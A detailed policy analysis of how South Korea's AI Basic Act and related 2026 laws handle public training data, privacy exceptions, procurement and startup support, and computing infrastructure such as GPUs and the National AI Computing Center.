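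The January 2026 amendment expanded the legal basis for this work. It added a definition of training data, according to DLA Piper, and Digital Today reports that it also requires the master plan to cover the standards and scope for providing public data as training data. In April 2026 the ministry launched its first survey of the training data held by all ministries and public institutions, according to MLex's *South Korea to map public-sector AI training data in first nationwide survey* (2026). The survey was overdue, because the government needs to know what data it has before it can plan to release it.

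The Ministry of Science and ICT usually buys new datasets through open calls. On 12 August 2026, for example, it invited companies and institutions to apply to build data that several developers could share (*「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트 공동활용 데이터 지원사업(2차) 공고문*, 2026). This was the second call under a scheme that supports the independent model project.

The central platform is AI Hub, through which the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body, has released more than 600 types of training data since 2017. The service had already existed for years when the Act gave it a statutory role.

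Under the draft decree of September 2025, users should be able to search for datasets in one place on the platform, and the operator should organise and track the data, check its quality and connect the platform to other systems.

According to ITIF, the platform should be free for the private sector, but the Act also lets the government charge fees in certain cases. The draft decree would allow rates to vary by the type of data and its use, exempt public, nonprofit and educational users, and leave the full rules to a ministerial ordinance. If the ministry does charge for a dataset, companies are therefore the most likely to pay, even though the general rule of free access is meant for them.

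On 27 August 2026, the ministry and NIA made 29 datasets available free of charge, the ministry's largest recent release. The datasets came from the five teams that took part in the first stage of the independent model project. They contain about 35.4 million items, or an estimated 1.56 trillion tokens, according to Shin & Kim's *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트로 확보한 AI 학습용 데이터 29종 본격 개방* (2026). The government had spent 15 billion won, roughly 10 million US dollars, on building and processing data for that stage.

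| Team | Main data released |
|---|---|
| Naver Cloud | 2.34 million public videos and 520,000 broadcast videos, with text descriptions and spoken questions and answers based on them |
| Upstage | About a trillion tokens for the first stage of training a large model, and 500,000 items for later training |
| SK Telecom | Multi-step reasoning problems in mathematics, science and law; about 10,000 items for testing models against Korean law and social values |
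| NC AI | Seven datasets for skills such as long conversations, based on material such as factory documents and recorded complaint calls |
| LG AI Research | More than 170,000 video clips of housework in 50 Korean homes, labelled for use in robotics |

Before the teams' data was released, NIA and the Telecommunications Technology Association checked its quality, screened it for personal information and harmful content, and removed material with licence restrictions. Any Korean company, researcher or student can now download most of it for free. For some datasets, users have to apply separately and work inside a secure online environment called the "safe zone".

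Shin & Kim report that the release is, in theory, large enough to train a model with 70 to 80 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. This estimate matches an older rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers of leading models now often use many times more tokens per parameter, so most companies would combine these datasets with their own. The more specialised material may be more valuable than the number of tokens, because a startup can collect public text from the web but would struggle to film 50 households doing chores.

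The teams had to release at least half of the data they built with this money. Four teams released everything that passed the checks, while LG AI Research statistically selected a smaller share that still met the minimum. This requirement was a term of one project, and other government projects could have different terms or none. The government has since created a general rule in the Act.

### From the master plan to a legal duty

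The master plan required the science ministry to propose, by mid-2026, a duty to register training data from government projects in AI Hub. The Cabinet approved an amendment imposing this duty on 13 October, as 연지안 reported in Financial News (2026). The Cabinet normally approves a bill after the Assembly passes it and just before the president promulgates it. The duty is scheduled to take effect in April 2027, six months after promulgation.

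People who build or produce training data while carrying out government projects must link it to AI Hub or provide it there, so that anyone can find and use it more easily. The science minister and the heads of other agencies may provide financial, technical and administrative support. The amendment also requires measures to keep the quality of the data stable.

Project operators can withhold data if they judge that a listed exemption applies. The exemptions include trade secrets, national security, and infringement of privacy or copyright. A presidential decree will set out the full list. These exemptions are reasonable. A hospital shouldn't have to publish patient records because a ministry paid for the project, and a company might refuse to take part if it had to hand over its manufacturing methods.

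But operators decide whether an exemption applies, at least at first, and they can describe much useful data as a trade secret. The effect of the duty will depend on the decree, which the ministry still has to revise before April. Officials could, for example, require a written reason for each refusal, or ask operators to remove the sensitive part of a dataset and share the rest. Without such a check, the general duty could bring in less data than the independent model project did with its fixed minimum of half.

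The Cabinet approved a companion change to the data industry law on the same day. Public and private organisations run many separate data platforms, and the government wants people to be able to search them through a single service called "One-Window". The change lets the science minister ask public institutions and private companies to connect information about where their data is held to the service. Public institutions must agree unless they have a special reason not to, while companies can refuse. The minister may offer both groups technical and financial help.

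One-Window helps users find data, while the new duty in the AI Basic Act requires some data to be shared. A startup looking for recordings of Korean speech might learn through One-Window that a public broadcaster has some, but the broadcaster would not have to hand them over. If a government project had paid for the recordings, the new duty would require the project operator to make them available through AI Hub, unless an exemption applied.

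This is one of the clearest cases so far of the master plan leading to a change in the law. The Cabinet approved the change about eight months after the final plan, and the duty will apply after another six months, which is quick for legislation but slow compared with the development of AI.

### Personal data and the privacy law

AI Hub can't supply all the data developers want, partly because its operators screen out personal information, which some AI systems need. For example, a service that detects phone fraud has to learn from real voices, and a delivery robot has to recognise people in the street. To address this, the Assembly passed an amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act on 20 August 2026. An Assembly committee had prepared the bill from two earlier drafts. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) enforces the Act.

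Companies often hold personal data lawfully because customers consented to its collection or because the company needed it to carry out a contract. Using the data for a new purpose, such as training AI, requires fresh consent or another legal basis. One possible basis was the developer's "legitimate interests". The Korea Legislation Research Institute explains that these interests had to clearly outweigh the rights of the people concerned, and that the developer needed measures to protect safety and those rights. Otherwise, developers generally had to use anonymised data or pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and other identifying details.

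Some companies obtained exemptions of two to four years through a "regulatory sandbox", a programme that lets them test new technology under certain conditions. The time limit is a drawback for companies that want to build lasting products.

PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) describes the new exception, which allows developers to use lawfully collected personal information to develop AI. It applies where anonymised or pseudonymised data would make the work difficult or substantially limit it, or where the use is necessary for AI development in the public interest. The PIPC must review the case, and the developer must take stronger measures to protect privacy.

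The word "or" would let a company qualify on technical grounds alone, even if its product were purely commercial. However, the heading of the same press release mentions only development in the public interest, and the English text is an unofficial translation. If developers have to meet both conditions, the exception is much narrower.

As a safeguard, the amendment requires developers who handle sensitive data, or information that uniquely identifies a person, to assess the risks and plan how to reduce them. They must also disclose this use of data in their privacy policies, and the PIPC must publish information on how the exception is working. The PIPC plans a shorter review for technology identical or similar to what it has already examined.

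Companies will probably value that shorter review most, since a developer working on a common problem could rely on an earlier decision. This also makes the first decisions more important, because if the PIPC approves weak safeguards once, later applicants may ask for the same treatment.

The Assembly could have put this exception in the AI Basic Act, which already deals with training data. The PIPC argues that the rule belongs in the general privacy law because exemptions in industry-promotion laws have not protected privacy well enough. This division is sensible because the regulator that approves the use of the data isn't also responsible for building up the AI industry. But one of the most valuable permissions for Korean AI developers therefore comes from outside the law meant to promote them.

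The privacy exception and the AI Hub duty will also help different kinds of companies. The exception is most useful to companies that already hold large amounts of personal data, such as online platforms, banks and telecoms operators. A new company with few customers has little data to reuse, so it stands to gain more from shared datasets.

Neither change could have helped any Korean model released in 2026. The privacy amendment takes effect six months after promulgation, so it cannot start before late February 2027, and the AI Hub duty follows in April.

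## Support for firms and skilled people

Articles 16 to 22 of the AI Basic Act support particular companies and people, such as a startup that needs investors or an engineer who wants to specialise in AI, whereas research, standards and training data can help anyone in the industry. The January 2026 amendment expanded this targeted support, and the main additions took effect on 21 July. Public bodies now have to consider AI products first when making purchases, ministries can use a state venture fund to back AI startups, and the state can help some people pay for AI services.

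Most of the support is still optional. The table separates duties from powers, using ITIF as the source for the original articles and Digital Today and Shin & Kim for the additions.

| Article | What the state must do | What the state may do |
|---|---|---|
| 16. Adopting AI | Consider AI products first when buying | Support product development, consulting, training and adoption costs |
| 17. Small and medium-sized firms | Give them priority in AI support | – |
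| 17-2. Cost of AI services | – | Pay all or part of the cost for eligible people |
| 18. Startups | – | Help with training, commercialisation and finance, including through the state venture fund |
| 19. AI in other industries | Make policies that encourage it | Favour such projects in national research funding |
| 20. Rules | Improve laws and systems that affect the AI industry | Support studies and public consultation |
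| 21. Specialists | Train people in Korea | Attract people from abroad |
| 22. Foreign markets | Follow global trends and promote cooperation | Help companies expand abroad |

The Act's duties mostly require the government to have a policy, while nearly all the spending is discretionary. Article 17 is unusual because it combines a duty with discretion. The government must give smaller firms priority when it provides support, but it does not have to provide any.

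### Help with adopting AI

Under Article 16, national and local governments may help businesses and public institutions start using AI. They can support the development and distribution of AI products, help pay for adoption, and offer advice and training to small businesses and venture firms.

The science ministry's programme for AI in public services, for example, had 28 projects under way with other ministries by May 2026, according to Shin & Kim's *공공 인공지능 전환(AX) 본격화* (2026). One of them, which the ministry selected through an open call in 2025, is a system for inspecting imported food, developed with the food safety ministry. Two companies, Infovalley Korea and ATOZ, are doing the work on a budget of 2.55 billion won (about 1.7 million US dollars) for the year to December 2026. A contract of this size could keep a small supplier going for a year or more, but would make little difference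 to a conglomerate. If all 28 projects cost as much, the total would be about 71 billion won.

In February 2025, the Ministry of SMEs and Startups (중소벤처기업부) proposed raising Korea from 12th to 5th place by 2027 in an international assessment of AI use by small and medium-sized firms (*AI 스타트업 육성을 통한 AI 활용 확산방안*, 2025). It also wanted half of these firms to be using AI by then. Using AI can mean anything from trying a free chatbot to redesigning a production line, so the second target may be much easier to reach than it sounds.

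### What "consider first" requires

Article 16(3) requires state institutions and certain other public bodies to give AI products and services priority consideration when they buy products or commission services for their work. Edaily (이데일리), in its report on the Act's first half-year, calls this a priority "review", which is an accurate term for such a limited duty.

Suppose a ministry needs software to sort letters from the public. The official in charge has to find out whether an AI product could do the job before settling on ordinary software. If there is a suitable one, the official has to consider it seriously, but can still reject it for being too expensive, inaccurate or insecure. The rule doesn't oblige officials to buy AI or to spend a set share of their budget on it, so an official who examined an AI product, noted good reasons against it and bought something else would most likely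 have complied.

The duty would be hard to enforce, because an official can always find a reason to prefer a familiar product. A second part of the amendment may therefore matter more. Digital Today reports that officials who buy or use AI products no longer have to compensate their institution if the purchase causes a loss, unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. This removes one reason to avoid new technology, but a failed project can still lead to a critical audit or damage a career.

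Officials also need to know what counts as an AI product. In the draft decree that Shin & Kim summarise, a product qualifies if the Korea AI and Software Industry Association (KOSA) confirms that it uses AI, or if the science ministry adds it by public notice. KOSA considers whether the product learns or makes inferences and how much this contributes to what the product does, according to iNews24's *라온시큐어 '원쉴드', AI 제품·서비스 확인서 획득* (2026). It confirmed OneShield, a Raonsecure security tool that stops people from leaking confidential information to chatbots. A month earlier, the AI company 42Maru obtained confirmation for a small language model and a system that looks up documents before it answers, according to ZDNet Korea's *포티투마루, 정부 공인 AI 제품·서비스로 공공 진출 탄력* (2026).

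KOSA's confirmation establishes that a product contains AI, not that it works well. The Public Procurement Service, the government's central buying agency, is developing separate criteria for performance, reliability, transparency and risk management, according to *AI-Specific Evaluation Framework for Public Procurement in Korea*, an entry in an OECD policy database. Confirmation also doesn't settle whether a product is high-impact AI. Companies have to go through a different procedure for that, as the lawyer 이광욱 (2026) notes in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*. A startup selling recruitment software to a ministry, for example, might need to go through both KOSA's confirmation and the high-impact procedure.

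Confirmed products have had four advantages in public tenders since August, according to NewsTomato's *AI기본법 2막…규제 넘어 K-AI 생태계 키운다* (2026):

- easier entry to contracts under which several suppliers offer similar products to public buyers
- extra points for reliability when the buyer assesses bidders for a contract with a fixed total price
- no need for a record of past deliveries in software contracts with fixed unit prices
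- use of the certificate as technical evidence when a company applies for "innovative product" status

These advantages are more concrete than the duty to consider AI first. The third is probably the most valuable to a startup, because a new company can't show past deliveries until it wins its first contract.

None of this guarantees that the money goes to Korean companies. The test that iNews24 describes is about the technology, so a foreign supplier's product could presumably pass it too. To steer buyers towards domestic products, the government has a separate online portal called Konavi, introduced in July 2026, where public buyers can look up Korean AI and software products and see which other institutions already use them. 한 (2026) reports in *공공 발주 돕는 AI·SW 포털 '코나비' 첫선…국산 솔루션 한눈에* that one aim is to reduce the habit of repeatedly buying foreign software.

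Public procurement could become a large market for AI firms. The Public Procurement Service bought 1.02 trillion won of AI and other innovative goods and services in 2024, and it aims to buy 2 trillion won by 2028 and 3 trillion in 2030, according to MLex's *South Korea to increase public purchases of AI, other innovation goods* (2026). The first target requires growth of about 18% a year. But AI is only part of the total, so the agency could meet both targets even if AI suppliers' sales grew much less.

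Speed is a bigger problem. According to *기획부터 본사업까지 4년…낡은 조달 혁신 없인 '공공 AX' 성공없다* (최, 2026), a public body can take four years to get from planning a project to starting the main work. Speakers at a National Assembly forum in August called for fast tracks to shorten the process. At that pace, an agency that began planning in summer 2026 might not start its main project until 2030. By then the product it first considered would be badly out of date, and a small supplier might have run out of money.

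Winning the contract brings further risks. ZDNet Korea's *AI 공공조달 문턱 낮아졌지만* (2026) explains that data and models keep changing after delivery, so the buyer and supplier need to agree in advance who pays for updates, who keeps the system accurate and who is responsible for a security breach. A startup that accepts unlimited responsibility for a ministry's system could lose more on the contract than it earns. The amendment's protection from liability covers the officials who buy the product, but not the company that supplies it.

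### Money and customers for startups

Article 18 allows the government to train founders, help them turn research into products, assist them with finance and support organisations that work with AI startups. The amendment also allows it to use the Korea Fund of Funds, which puts public money into private venture funds that then choose the companies.

Under the new procedure, a ministry that wants to support AI startups first consults the Ministry of SMEs and Startups. It can then ask Korea Venture Investment, which manages the Fund of Funds, to draw up an investment plan for the AI industry that reflects what the two ministries agreed. This request opens a source of funding but does not guarantee money to any particular startup, because each one has to persuade a venture fund to invest.

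This arrangement has an advantage over grants because investors who risk their own money have a reason to choose carefully. However, it disadvantages startups whose work is useful but unlikely to earn large returns. A research grant might suit a company developing AI for a rare disease much better than a venture fund would.

The amendment also provides for a public fund through which ordinary people could invest in AI startups alongside national and local governments. That would give the public a share of any profits from an industry their taxes support. But most startups fail, so the fund would need to spread its investments widely and explain the risk to small savers.

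The government's February 2025 plan aimed to raise the number of Korean AI "unicorns", private startups worth at least a billion dollars, from none to five by 2027. It also directed 5 trillion won of support towards AI, semiconductors and other growth fields, according to smartcity.go.kr's *Announcement of 'AI Utilization and Expansion Plan through Fostering AI Startups'* (2025). The number of unicorns is a doubtful measure of success, because a company can reach a billion-dollar valuation in an investment boom without many customers.

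The plan identified a lack of demand for startups' products as one of their main problems, and startups agree. In June 2026 the Korea Startup Forum, an industry association, asked the government to become AI startups' first customer. Its chair, Kim Jae-won, said Korea already had much of the necessary technology, capital and talent, according to 이데일리's *정부가 AI 스타트업 첫 고객 돼야* (2026). If Kim is right, the procurement rules could do more for startups than another investment fund. A first customer brings revenue and gives the company an example to show the next buyer.

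### Help with the cost of AI services

Article 17-2 allows, but does not require, national and local governments to pay all or part of the cost of AI products and services for people who have difficulty using them. The amendment separately defines "AI-vulnerable groups" and requires the government to take their views into account when it makes AI policy.

NewsTomato reports that the rules that took effect in July cover people with disabilities, people aged 65 or over, recipients of basic welfare support and others on low incomes. They also cover job seekers and women whose careers have been interrupted. Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared* reported that the May draft included farm workers, and Shin & Kim also list employees of small and medium-sized firms outside the Seoul region. The science ministry reasoned that people who can't afford powerful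 AI services could fall behind those who can.

Students and graduates of universities outside the Seoul region and people trained in science and engineering are also eligible for help with costs. Many of them aren't poor. Including them makes Article 17-2 partly a talent policy, since young engineers will learn faster with access to the best coding tools.

Eligibility is so broad that helping everyone who qualifies would be expensive. Korea has roughly ten million people aged 65 or over. Paying 10,000 won (about seven dollars) a month for each of them would cost 1.2 trillion won a year, more than the Public Procurement Service spent on all innovative goods in 2024. A ministry or city will have to choose a much smaller group, and it would help the most people by starting with those who would otherwise go without.

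The subsidy would also create demand for AI services, though not necessarily Korean ones. If recipients could choose any service, many would probably pick an American chatbot. Restricting the subsidy to Korean services would help the domestic industry more, but it would leave some recipients with a worse product.

Lawmakers may expand the list again. One of the bills that 안 described in August would add children and teenagers so that the government makes policies to protect them from harm. A twelve-year-old may need limits on AI, whereas a pensioner may need help getting access to it, and a single legal category could easily obscure that difference.

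### AI in factories and improving the rules

Article 19 requires the government to encourage other industries to combine AI with their own work, and lets it favour such projects when it allocates research money. In mid-2026 several ministries published a strategy for this, "Manufacturing AI 2030", which follows from the master plan. The industry ministry developed it over about six months with the science ministry, the Ministry of SMEs and Startups and 23 private experts from the Strategy Council's manufacturing task force, according to a July newsletter from Shin & Kim (2026).

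Besides the AI Basic Act, support for firms also rests on the industry ministry's own statute on digital technology in industry. Amendments that took effect on 1 July 2026 renamed the committee under that statute and gave it a broader role, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Promotion of Industrial Digital Transformation and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence*. A factory owner looking for help may have to deal with two ministries and two laws. Article 19 of the AI Basic Act gives the science ministry a reason to coordinate with the industry ministry, but it doesn't merge their programmes.

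Companies outside the capital are also hard to reach. Ha Jung-woo, the Council's vice chair, told a forum in the National Assembly on 26 October that the success of Korea's move to AI depends on regional industry. He had found enthusiasm in the regions, but also a gap between the policies officials design centrally and what arrives locally, according to Electronic Times' *하정우 부위원장 “AI 대전환 성패는 지역이 좌우”* (2026).

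Article 20 requires the government to improve laws and systems so that the AI industry can develop. Such changes cost little compared with other kinds of support, but they may matter a great deal to a company whose product is illegal or whose legal position is unclear. The clearest example so far is the Strategy Council's November decision, which 김 reported, to revise existing laws before writing new ones. The article sets no deadline and doesn't identify any particular law, so a company couldn't easily use it to demand a change.

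### Skilled people and foreign markets

Under Article 21, the science ministry must train AI specialists in Korea. It may, but need not, attract experts from abroad by keeping track of them, building networks with them, helping them find jobs in Korea and cooperating with foreign institutions. The amendment's provisions on support for specialists have applied since January.

In May 2026 the Ministry of SMEs and Startups invited applications for a scheme that matches startups with graduates of government AI courses. Each company hires graduates to work on a problem it wants to solve with AI and receives money to develop its business, according to 중소벤처기업부's *2026년도 창업패키지(AI 인재 실증형) 창업기업 모집공고* (2026). The scheme is open to companies up to seven years old in five "deep tech" fields.

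Placing graduates on real projects at startups is a sensible way to make training useful, because they learn more from a project than from another course. It also helps with startups' hiring problem, at least for a while. Once the graduates have experience, a larger company can offer them better pay, and the startup has to recruit again if they leave. The country still benefits if they move to another Korean employer, but it gains little if they move to California.

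Training can't quickly supply the small number of researchers who can lead a frontier AI project. Korea has to compete with American companies for them on pay, computing power and freedom to choose their work. Article 21 requires the government to support training but only permits it to act on recruitment, which is harder.

Article 22 also requires the government to follow global AI trends and promote international cooperation, but lets it decide whether to help companies expand abroad. That help can include market information, joint research, marketing, participation in international standards work and contacts with foreign investors. The government may subsidise public or private organisations to provide it. Most of these services are more useful to a company that has never sold outside Korea than to a large exporter, which already has offices and lawyers in its main markets.

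### A startup and a conglomerate

The AI Basic Act offers some support to both startups and large companies. For example, a four-year-old startup with 20 employees could seek support for its AI software that finds defects on production lines, and so could a large electronics conglomerate developing similar software in its own laboratory.

| Kind of support | Startup | Conglomerate |
|---|---|---|
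| Adopting AI (16) | Eligible, with special attention to small firms in advice and training | Eligible |
| Selling to public bodies (16) | Can have its software confirmed and bid for some contracts without past deliveries | Can have its software confirmed, and probably has past deliveries already |
| Priority (17) | Yes | No |
| Startup finance (18) | Can seek investment from a fund with state money | Not eligible as a startup |
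| Research on AI in industry (19) | Can take part | Can take part |
| Specialists (21) | Can apply for a matched graduate and funding if its field qualifies | Can hire people whom the state has trained |
| Foreign markets (22) | Eligible | Eligible |

Article 17-2 does little for either company, because their customers are factories. The startup has more options, but it can't claim any of them as a right. It could meet every condition for a scheme and still get nothing if the budget has run out.

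The startup's priority matters most when the two companies apply for the same limited support. If a ministry could fund export advice for only one more company and both applicants were suitable, Article 17 would favour the startup. But if the ministry wanted a partner to test the software in 50 factories at once, the startup might be unable to do the work. The ministry could then choose the conglomerate, because priority for small firms doesn't require it to pick a company that can't deliver.

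Some programmes exclude conglomerates. In March 2026 the Ministry of SMEs and Startups (중소벤처기업부) announced a scheme to develop AI models for particular industries, described in *2026년도 중소기업기술혁신개발사업(도메인특화AI모델개발) 시행계획 공고* (2026). Only small and medium-sized firms, including startups, could apply, and they had four weeks to do so, from 9 April to 7 May. The ministry planned to sign agreements in July.

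### Should small firms come first?

ITIF wants the Assembly to remove the priority for small firms in Article 17. It argues that large companies account for most of Korea's AI investment and international competitiveness. Small firms are good at experimenting, but expensive research, mass production and exports usually need a large one. Favouring small firms by law may take resources away from the companies that could compete with American and Chinese rivals. ITIF prefers support that ignores size and goes to each kind of company for what it does best.

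The main reply is that small and medium-sized firms create many jobs and spread digital technology through the rest of the economy. ITIF accepts this point, which it takes from the OECD's 2023 review of Korean innovation policy. A world-class model from a large company does little to raise productivity if most workplaces never use it.

Neither argument settles the matter, because we can't judge what a subsidy would add from how much a company invests. The conglomerate in the example would probably pay for its own export advice if the state refused, but the startup might go without. Subsidizing the startup is therefore more likely to make a difference, even though the conglomerate invests far more. The reverse could be true for a costly research project with benefits that competitors can copy, because the conglomerate might not do the research without support and the startup couldn't do it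 at all.

ITIF is therefore right that a firm's size is a poor basis for awarding research money. Its case is much weaker for advice, training and help with adopting AI, where small firms tend to have the greatest need. The Assembly could keep the priority for small firms in those services and drop it for large research projects.

Deleting Article 17 might have little practical effect. Large companies already receive major support, and LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud were among the five teams in the first stage of the independent model project. The government chose those teams before the Act took effect, so its choice is weak evidence of how it will apply Article 17, but it does show that the government has been willing to work with large firms when a project needs their resources. Deleting the article also wouldn't open the March scheme to conglomerates, because that scheme belongs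 to a separate programme for innovation in small and medium-sized firms.

Favouring small firms can also discourage them from growing. Our startup might hesitate to hire or merge if it would then lose the priority that helped it succeed. The new procurement rules avoid this problem because a company of any size can have a product confirmed. Waiving the requirement for a record of past deliveries still mainly helps new suppliers, since established ones already have that record. The rule removes a specific obstacle and leaves companies to compete, which is close to what ITIF wants, and it gives the startup a better chance.

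### Do startups know about the support?

There is little evidence yet on how many startups know about or use the new support. Startup Alliance, a Korean organisation that works with startups, surveyed awareness of and readiness for the Act before it took effect, and Financial News' *World's First Implementation of AI Law* (2025) published a chart of the results. That was seven months before the July measures. A founder could also know the Act's labelling rules well without knowing that it offers help with public tenders.

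Companies' questions to the government suggest that they are paying more attention to their obligations under the Act than to the support it offers. The science ministry's support desk for the Act had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, and 212 of them (46%) concerned the duty to tell users about AI, according to Electronic Times' *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026). The sample isn't representative, because companies are more likely to contact the desk when a rule worries them and would probably take questions about investment or tenders to another agency.

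A useful survey would ask startups whether they had heard of the confirmation scheme, whether they had applied, how long the process took and whether it led to a sale. The last question matters most because a company earns nothing from a certificate until a public body signs a contract. By October, companies such as 42Maru and Raonsecure were announcing their certificates and saying they hoped to sell more to the public sector.

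## Clusters, test sites, data centres and chips

Articles 23 to 25 of the AI Basic Act cover places where AI companies can gather, facilities where they can test products, and data centres where they can train and run models. The state's biggest AI infrastructure projects, a national computing centre and the purchase of thousands of GPUs, began before the Act took effect. Korea has passed a separate law on AI data centres, which takes effect in March 2027 and does much more than Article 25 to speed up construction.

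Korea started far behind in computing power. In 2023 the country had 1,961 Nvidia H100 chips, while Meta alone had about 150,000, according to the National AI Committee's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025). One Korean company needed 120 days to train a model with 32 billion parameters on 512 H100s, while a foreign competitor with about 16,000 trained a model more than twelve times as large in 54 days.

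### What the three articles provide

Article 23 lets national and local governments designate AI clusters, where companies, research institutes and other organisations work close together. These clusters can receive administrative, financial and technical support, but the article does not guarantee a particular amount.

An agency can also coordinate support for clusters. A special provision opens this role to government-funded organisations that meet the conditions in the enforcement decree. Gwangju's AI industry agency became eligible under this provision, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"AI Basic Act" Passed by National Assembly... Gwangju "AI Cluster" Gains Momentum*.

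Article 24 allows national and local governments to build test facilities and to open equipment that certain public institutions already own. A startup that makes delivery robots, for example, might use a public test track instead of building its own. But the article doesn't require governments to do this, so the startup can't demand access.

Article 25 requires the government to pursue policies that encourage companies to build and run AI data centres. The government may provide financial and administrative support, help smaller firms and research institutes use data centres, and support a more even spread of them across the country. Support for regional balance is therefore optional under the Act, but in practice regional balance has become one of the main aims of data centre policy.

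### Which places have the status?

No place appears to have become a cluster under Article 23 by December 2026. Gwangju is the most obvious candidate. Its AI data centre has 880 H100s, of which the state had secured 416 for researchers and companies by early 2025. The city is also planning a second phase of its AI programme. Gwangju does not need cluster status for any of this, which may explain the lack of urgency in granting it.

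The land ministry's "AI pilot cities" programme is the nearest thing to a national test site. In March 2026, the ministry invited local governments to propose two such cities, one in the Daejeon and Chungcheong area and one in Gangwon. Each applicant had to bring in at least one private company. According to *AI 특화 시범도시 Q&A* (2026), the state wants to provide computing, data and exemptions from some rules, and let companies use the sites freely to develop and test AI. When the ministry published the Q&A, it had not decided how much national funding a city could get.

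The data centre law will add another kind of site, the AI data centre special zone.

| Kind of site | Basis | What it offers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cluster | Article 23 | Administrative, financial and technical support | Apparently none designated |
| AI pilot city | Land ministry programme | Test beds with computing, data and exemptions from rules | Call for two cities held in spring 2026 |
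| Data centre special zone | Data centre law | Roads, power, water and a simpler grid assessment | Applications can open after 10 March 2027 |

A city might reasonably want all three, but it would have to apply separately for benefits that overlap. Most of the applications would go to the science ministry, which could save time by accepting one set of documents.

### The National AI Computing Center

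The National AI Computing Center is the largest computing project in which the state has a direct stake. A consortium led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, is responsible for building it in Solaseado, a planned city in Haenam county on the south-west coast. The other members include Naver Cloud, Kakao and KT. On 29 May 2026 Bae said construction would begin in the second half of the year, according to The Asia Business Daily. The center should open in 2028 with more than 15,000 GPUs.

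*Doing Business In... 2026* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the same number and date for what is almost certainly the same project, which will offer subsidised computing capacity to research institutions, startups and smaller firms.

The government had hoped to open the centre sooner. Its February 2025 plan was for a company owned jointly by the state and private investors, with 400 billion won of equity by 2030. The company and other private data centre projects could share up to 2.5 trillion won in state-backed loans. Korean-designed chips were to provide half of the centre's computing by 2030. Under the ministries' follow-up plan of April 2025, the tender would close in May, the company would be set up by October, and the centre would open by 2027.

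No one bid in May, or in June when the government repeated the tender. The public sector was to own 51% of the company, so private partners would supply nearly half of the equity without control. They might also have had to buy back the state's shares later. The target for Korean chips made it even harder to predict whether customers would want the computing power.

In September 2025 the government cut the public stake to less than 30% and dropped the buyback condition and the required share of Korean chips. The Samsung SDS consortium then submitted the only bid.

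These concessions rescued the project but left the state a minority shareholder, unable to decide by itself who gets computing time or what they pay. It will have to protect startups and universities through the contract or subsidies. With only one bidder, the government also had little leverage to ask for better terms.

The choice of Haenam disappointed Gwangju. When the AI Basic Act passed in December 2024, the city expected the law's cluster provisions to help it attract the center. But the consortium chose the site, and Haenam has plenty of land and is close to large solar farms. This suggests cluster status matters less to investors than electricity.

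### How many GPUs does the state have?

By June 2026 the state had bought about 13,000 advanced GPUs, Nvidia's H200 and B200 models, with 1.46 trillion won (just under a billion US dollars) from a supplementary budget. 윤 (2026), in *[이재명 정부 1년]③'AI 3대 강국' 가시권 진입 성과...지속 가능한 생태계 구축은 과제* distinguishes this purchase from a figure often cited alongside it, the 260,000 GPUs that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised in October 2025 to supply to Korea on a priority basis. Most of those are for Samsung, SK, Hyundai Motor and Naver, and up to 50,000 are for the government.

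| GPUs | Number | Who gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Bought by the state by June 2026 | About 13,000 | The state |
| State target for the end of 2028 | At least 50,000 | The state |
| Promised by Nvidia | 260,000 | Four company groups and the state |

Officials sometimes blur the difference between public and private GPUs. In May 2026 the science ministry said the government would secure all 260,000 by 2030. The state can help by making it easier to build data centres, but Samsung and Hyundai will pay for their own chips and use them for their own purposes. University researchers gain nothing directly from those chips, so the relevant number for anyone who depends on public computing is 13,000, or 5% of the total.

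The target of 50,000 GPUs also appears with two dates. The master plan requires the science ministry to reach it by the end of 2028, but the background text to the same item gives 2030, as does The Asia Business Daily's *AIDC Special Act and GPU Procurement Positive... Inter-Ministerial Collaboration Remains Slow*. Only the earlier date binds the ministry. To meet it, the state needed about 37,000 more GPUs in the two and a half years after June 2026. President Lee had told the Assembly in November 2025 that the government would buy 15,000 in 2026, and buying about as many in each of the next two years would be enough.

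Even 50,000 chips may not be enough. The master plan acknowledges that they fall short of what a top-three power needs in number, performance and availability. Chips also become outdated quickly. An H200 that the state bought in 2025 will still work in 2028, but competitors will be training on newer generations by then.

#### Who can use them

The government intends the 50,000 GPUs for universities, research institutes, small businesses and venture companies. Teams in the independent model project also use the first 13,000. Because the national centre doesn't exist yet, the government placed them in the data centres of private cloud companies, which run them on its behalf.

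In their original calculation, in February 2025, officials assumed that a company needed 2,000 H100s to develop its own large model. Ten companies taking turns, five in each half of the year, would need 10,000, leaving none for a professor who wants 16 GPUs for a month or a hospital that wants to run an existing model. Each of the newer chips does more work, but a few model developers could still use up most of them.

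Other programmes fill some of the gap. For 2025 the government planned to use 1,166 GPUs from existing support schemes and rent or use another 2,600 privately owned ones, at a cost of 172.3 billion won. It also ordered a supercomputer with about 8,500 GPUs, mainly for scientific research. The Ministry of SMEs and Startups is due to launch a scheme in 2026 to give small manufacturers vouchers for cloud computing.

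The terms may soon change. The master plan gave the science ministry until mid-2026 to survey the country's GPUs, and until the end of the year to decide how to share out the state's. Ideally, the ministry would publish how many GPUs each group gets, for how long and at what price. Applicants could then see whether small users were getting a fair share, and companies that were turned down could decide whether to wait or rent elsewhere.

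### Buying Korean chips

Korean companies such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI design NPUs, chips specialised for AI calculations. Many NPUs use less electricity than a GPU to run a trained model. They are much less common than GPUs for training large models, partly because most developers write software for Nvidia's GPUs and would have to adapt it.

The government wants to buy Korean NPUs to create a market for them. The master plan requires the science ministry to draw up a purchasing plan with the industry ministry by the end of 2026, and then to acquire the chips in stages until the end of 2030. It also calls for an objective way of testing the chips and a council to coordinate chip policy.

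The plan doesn't say how many NPUs the state will buy, which makes the commitment weaker than both the one for GPUs and the 50% target that the government set for the national center and then dropped. Caution is reasonable because a fixed quota could leave researchers with chips they can't use. But a chip designer has to reserve manufacturing capacity long before delivery, and it can't use a promise of "stages" to secure that capacity or a loan.

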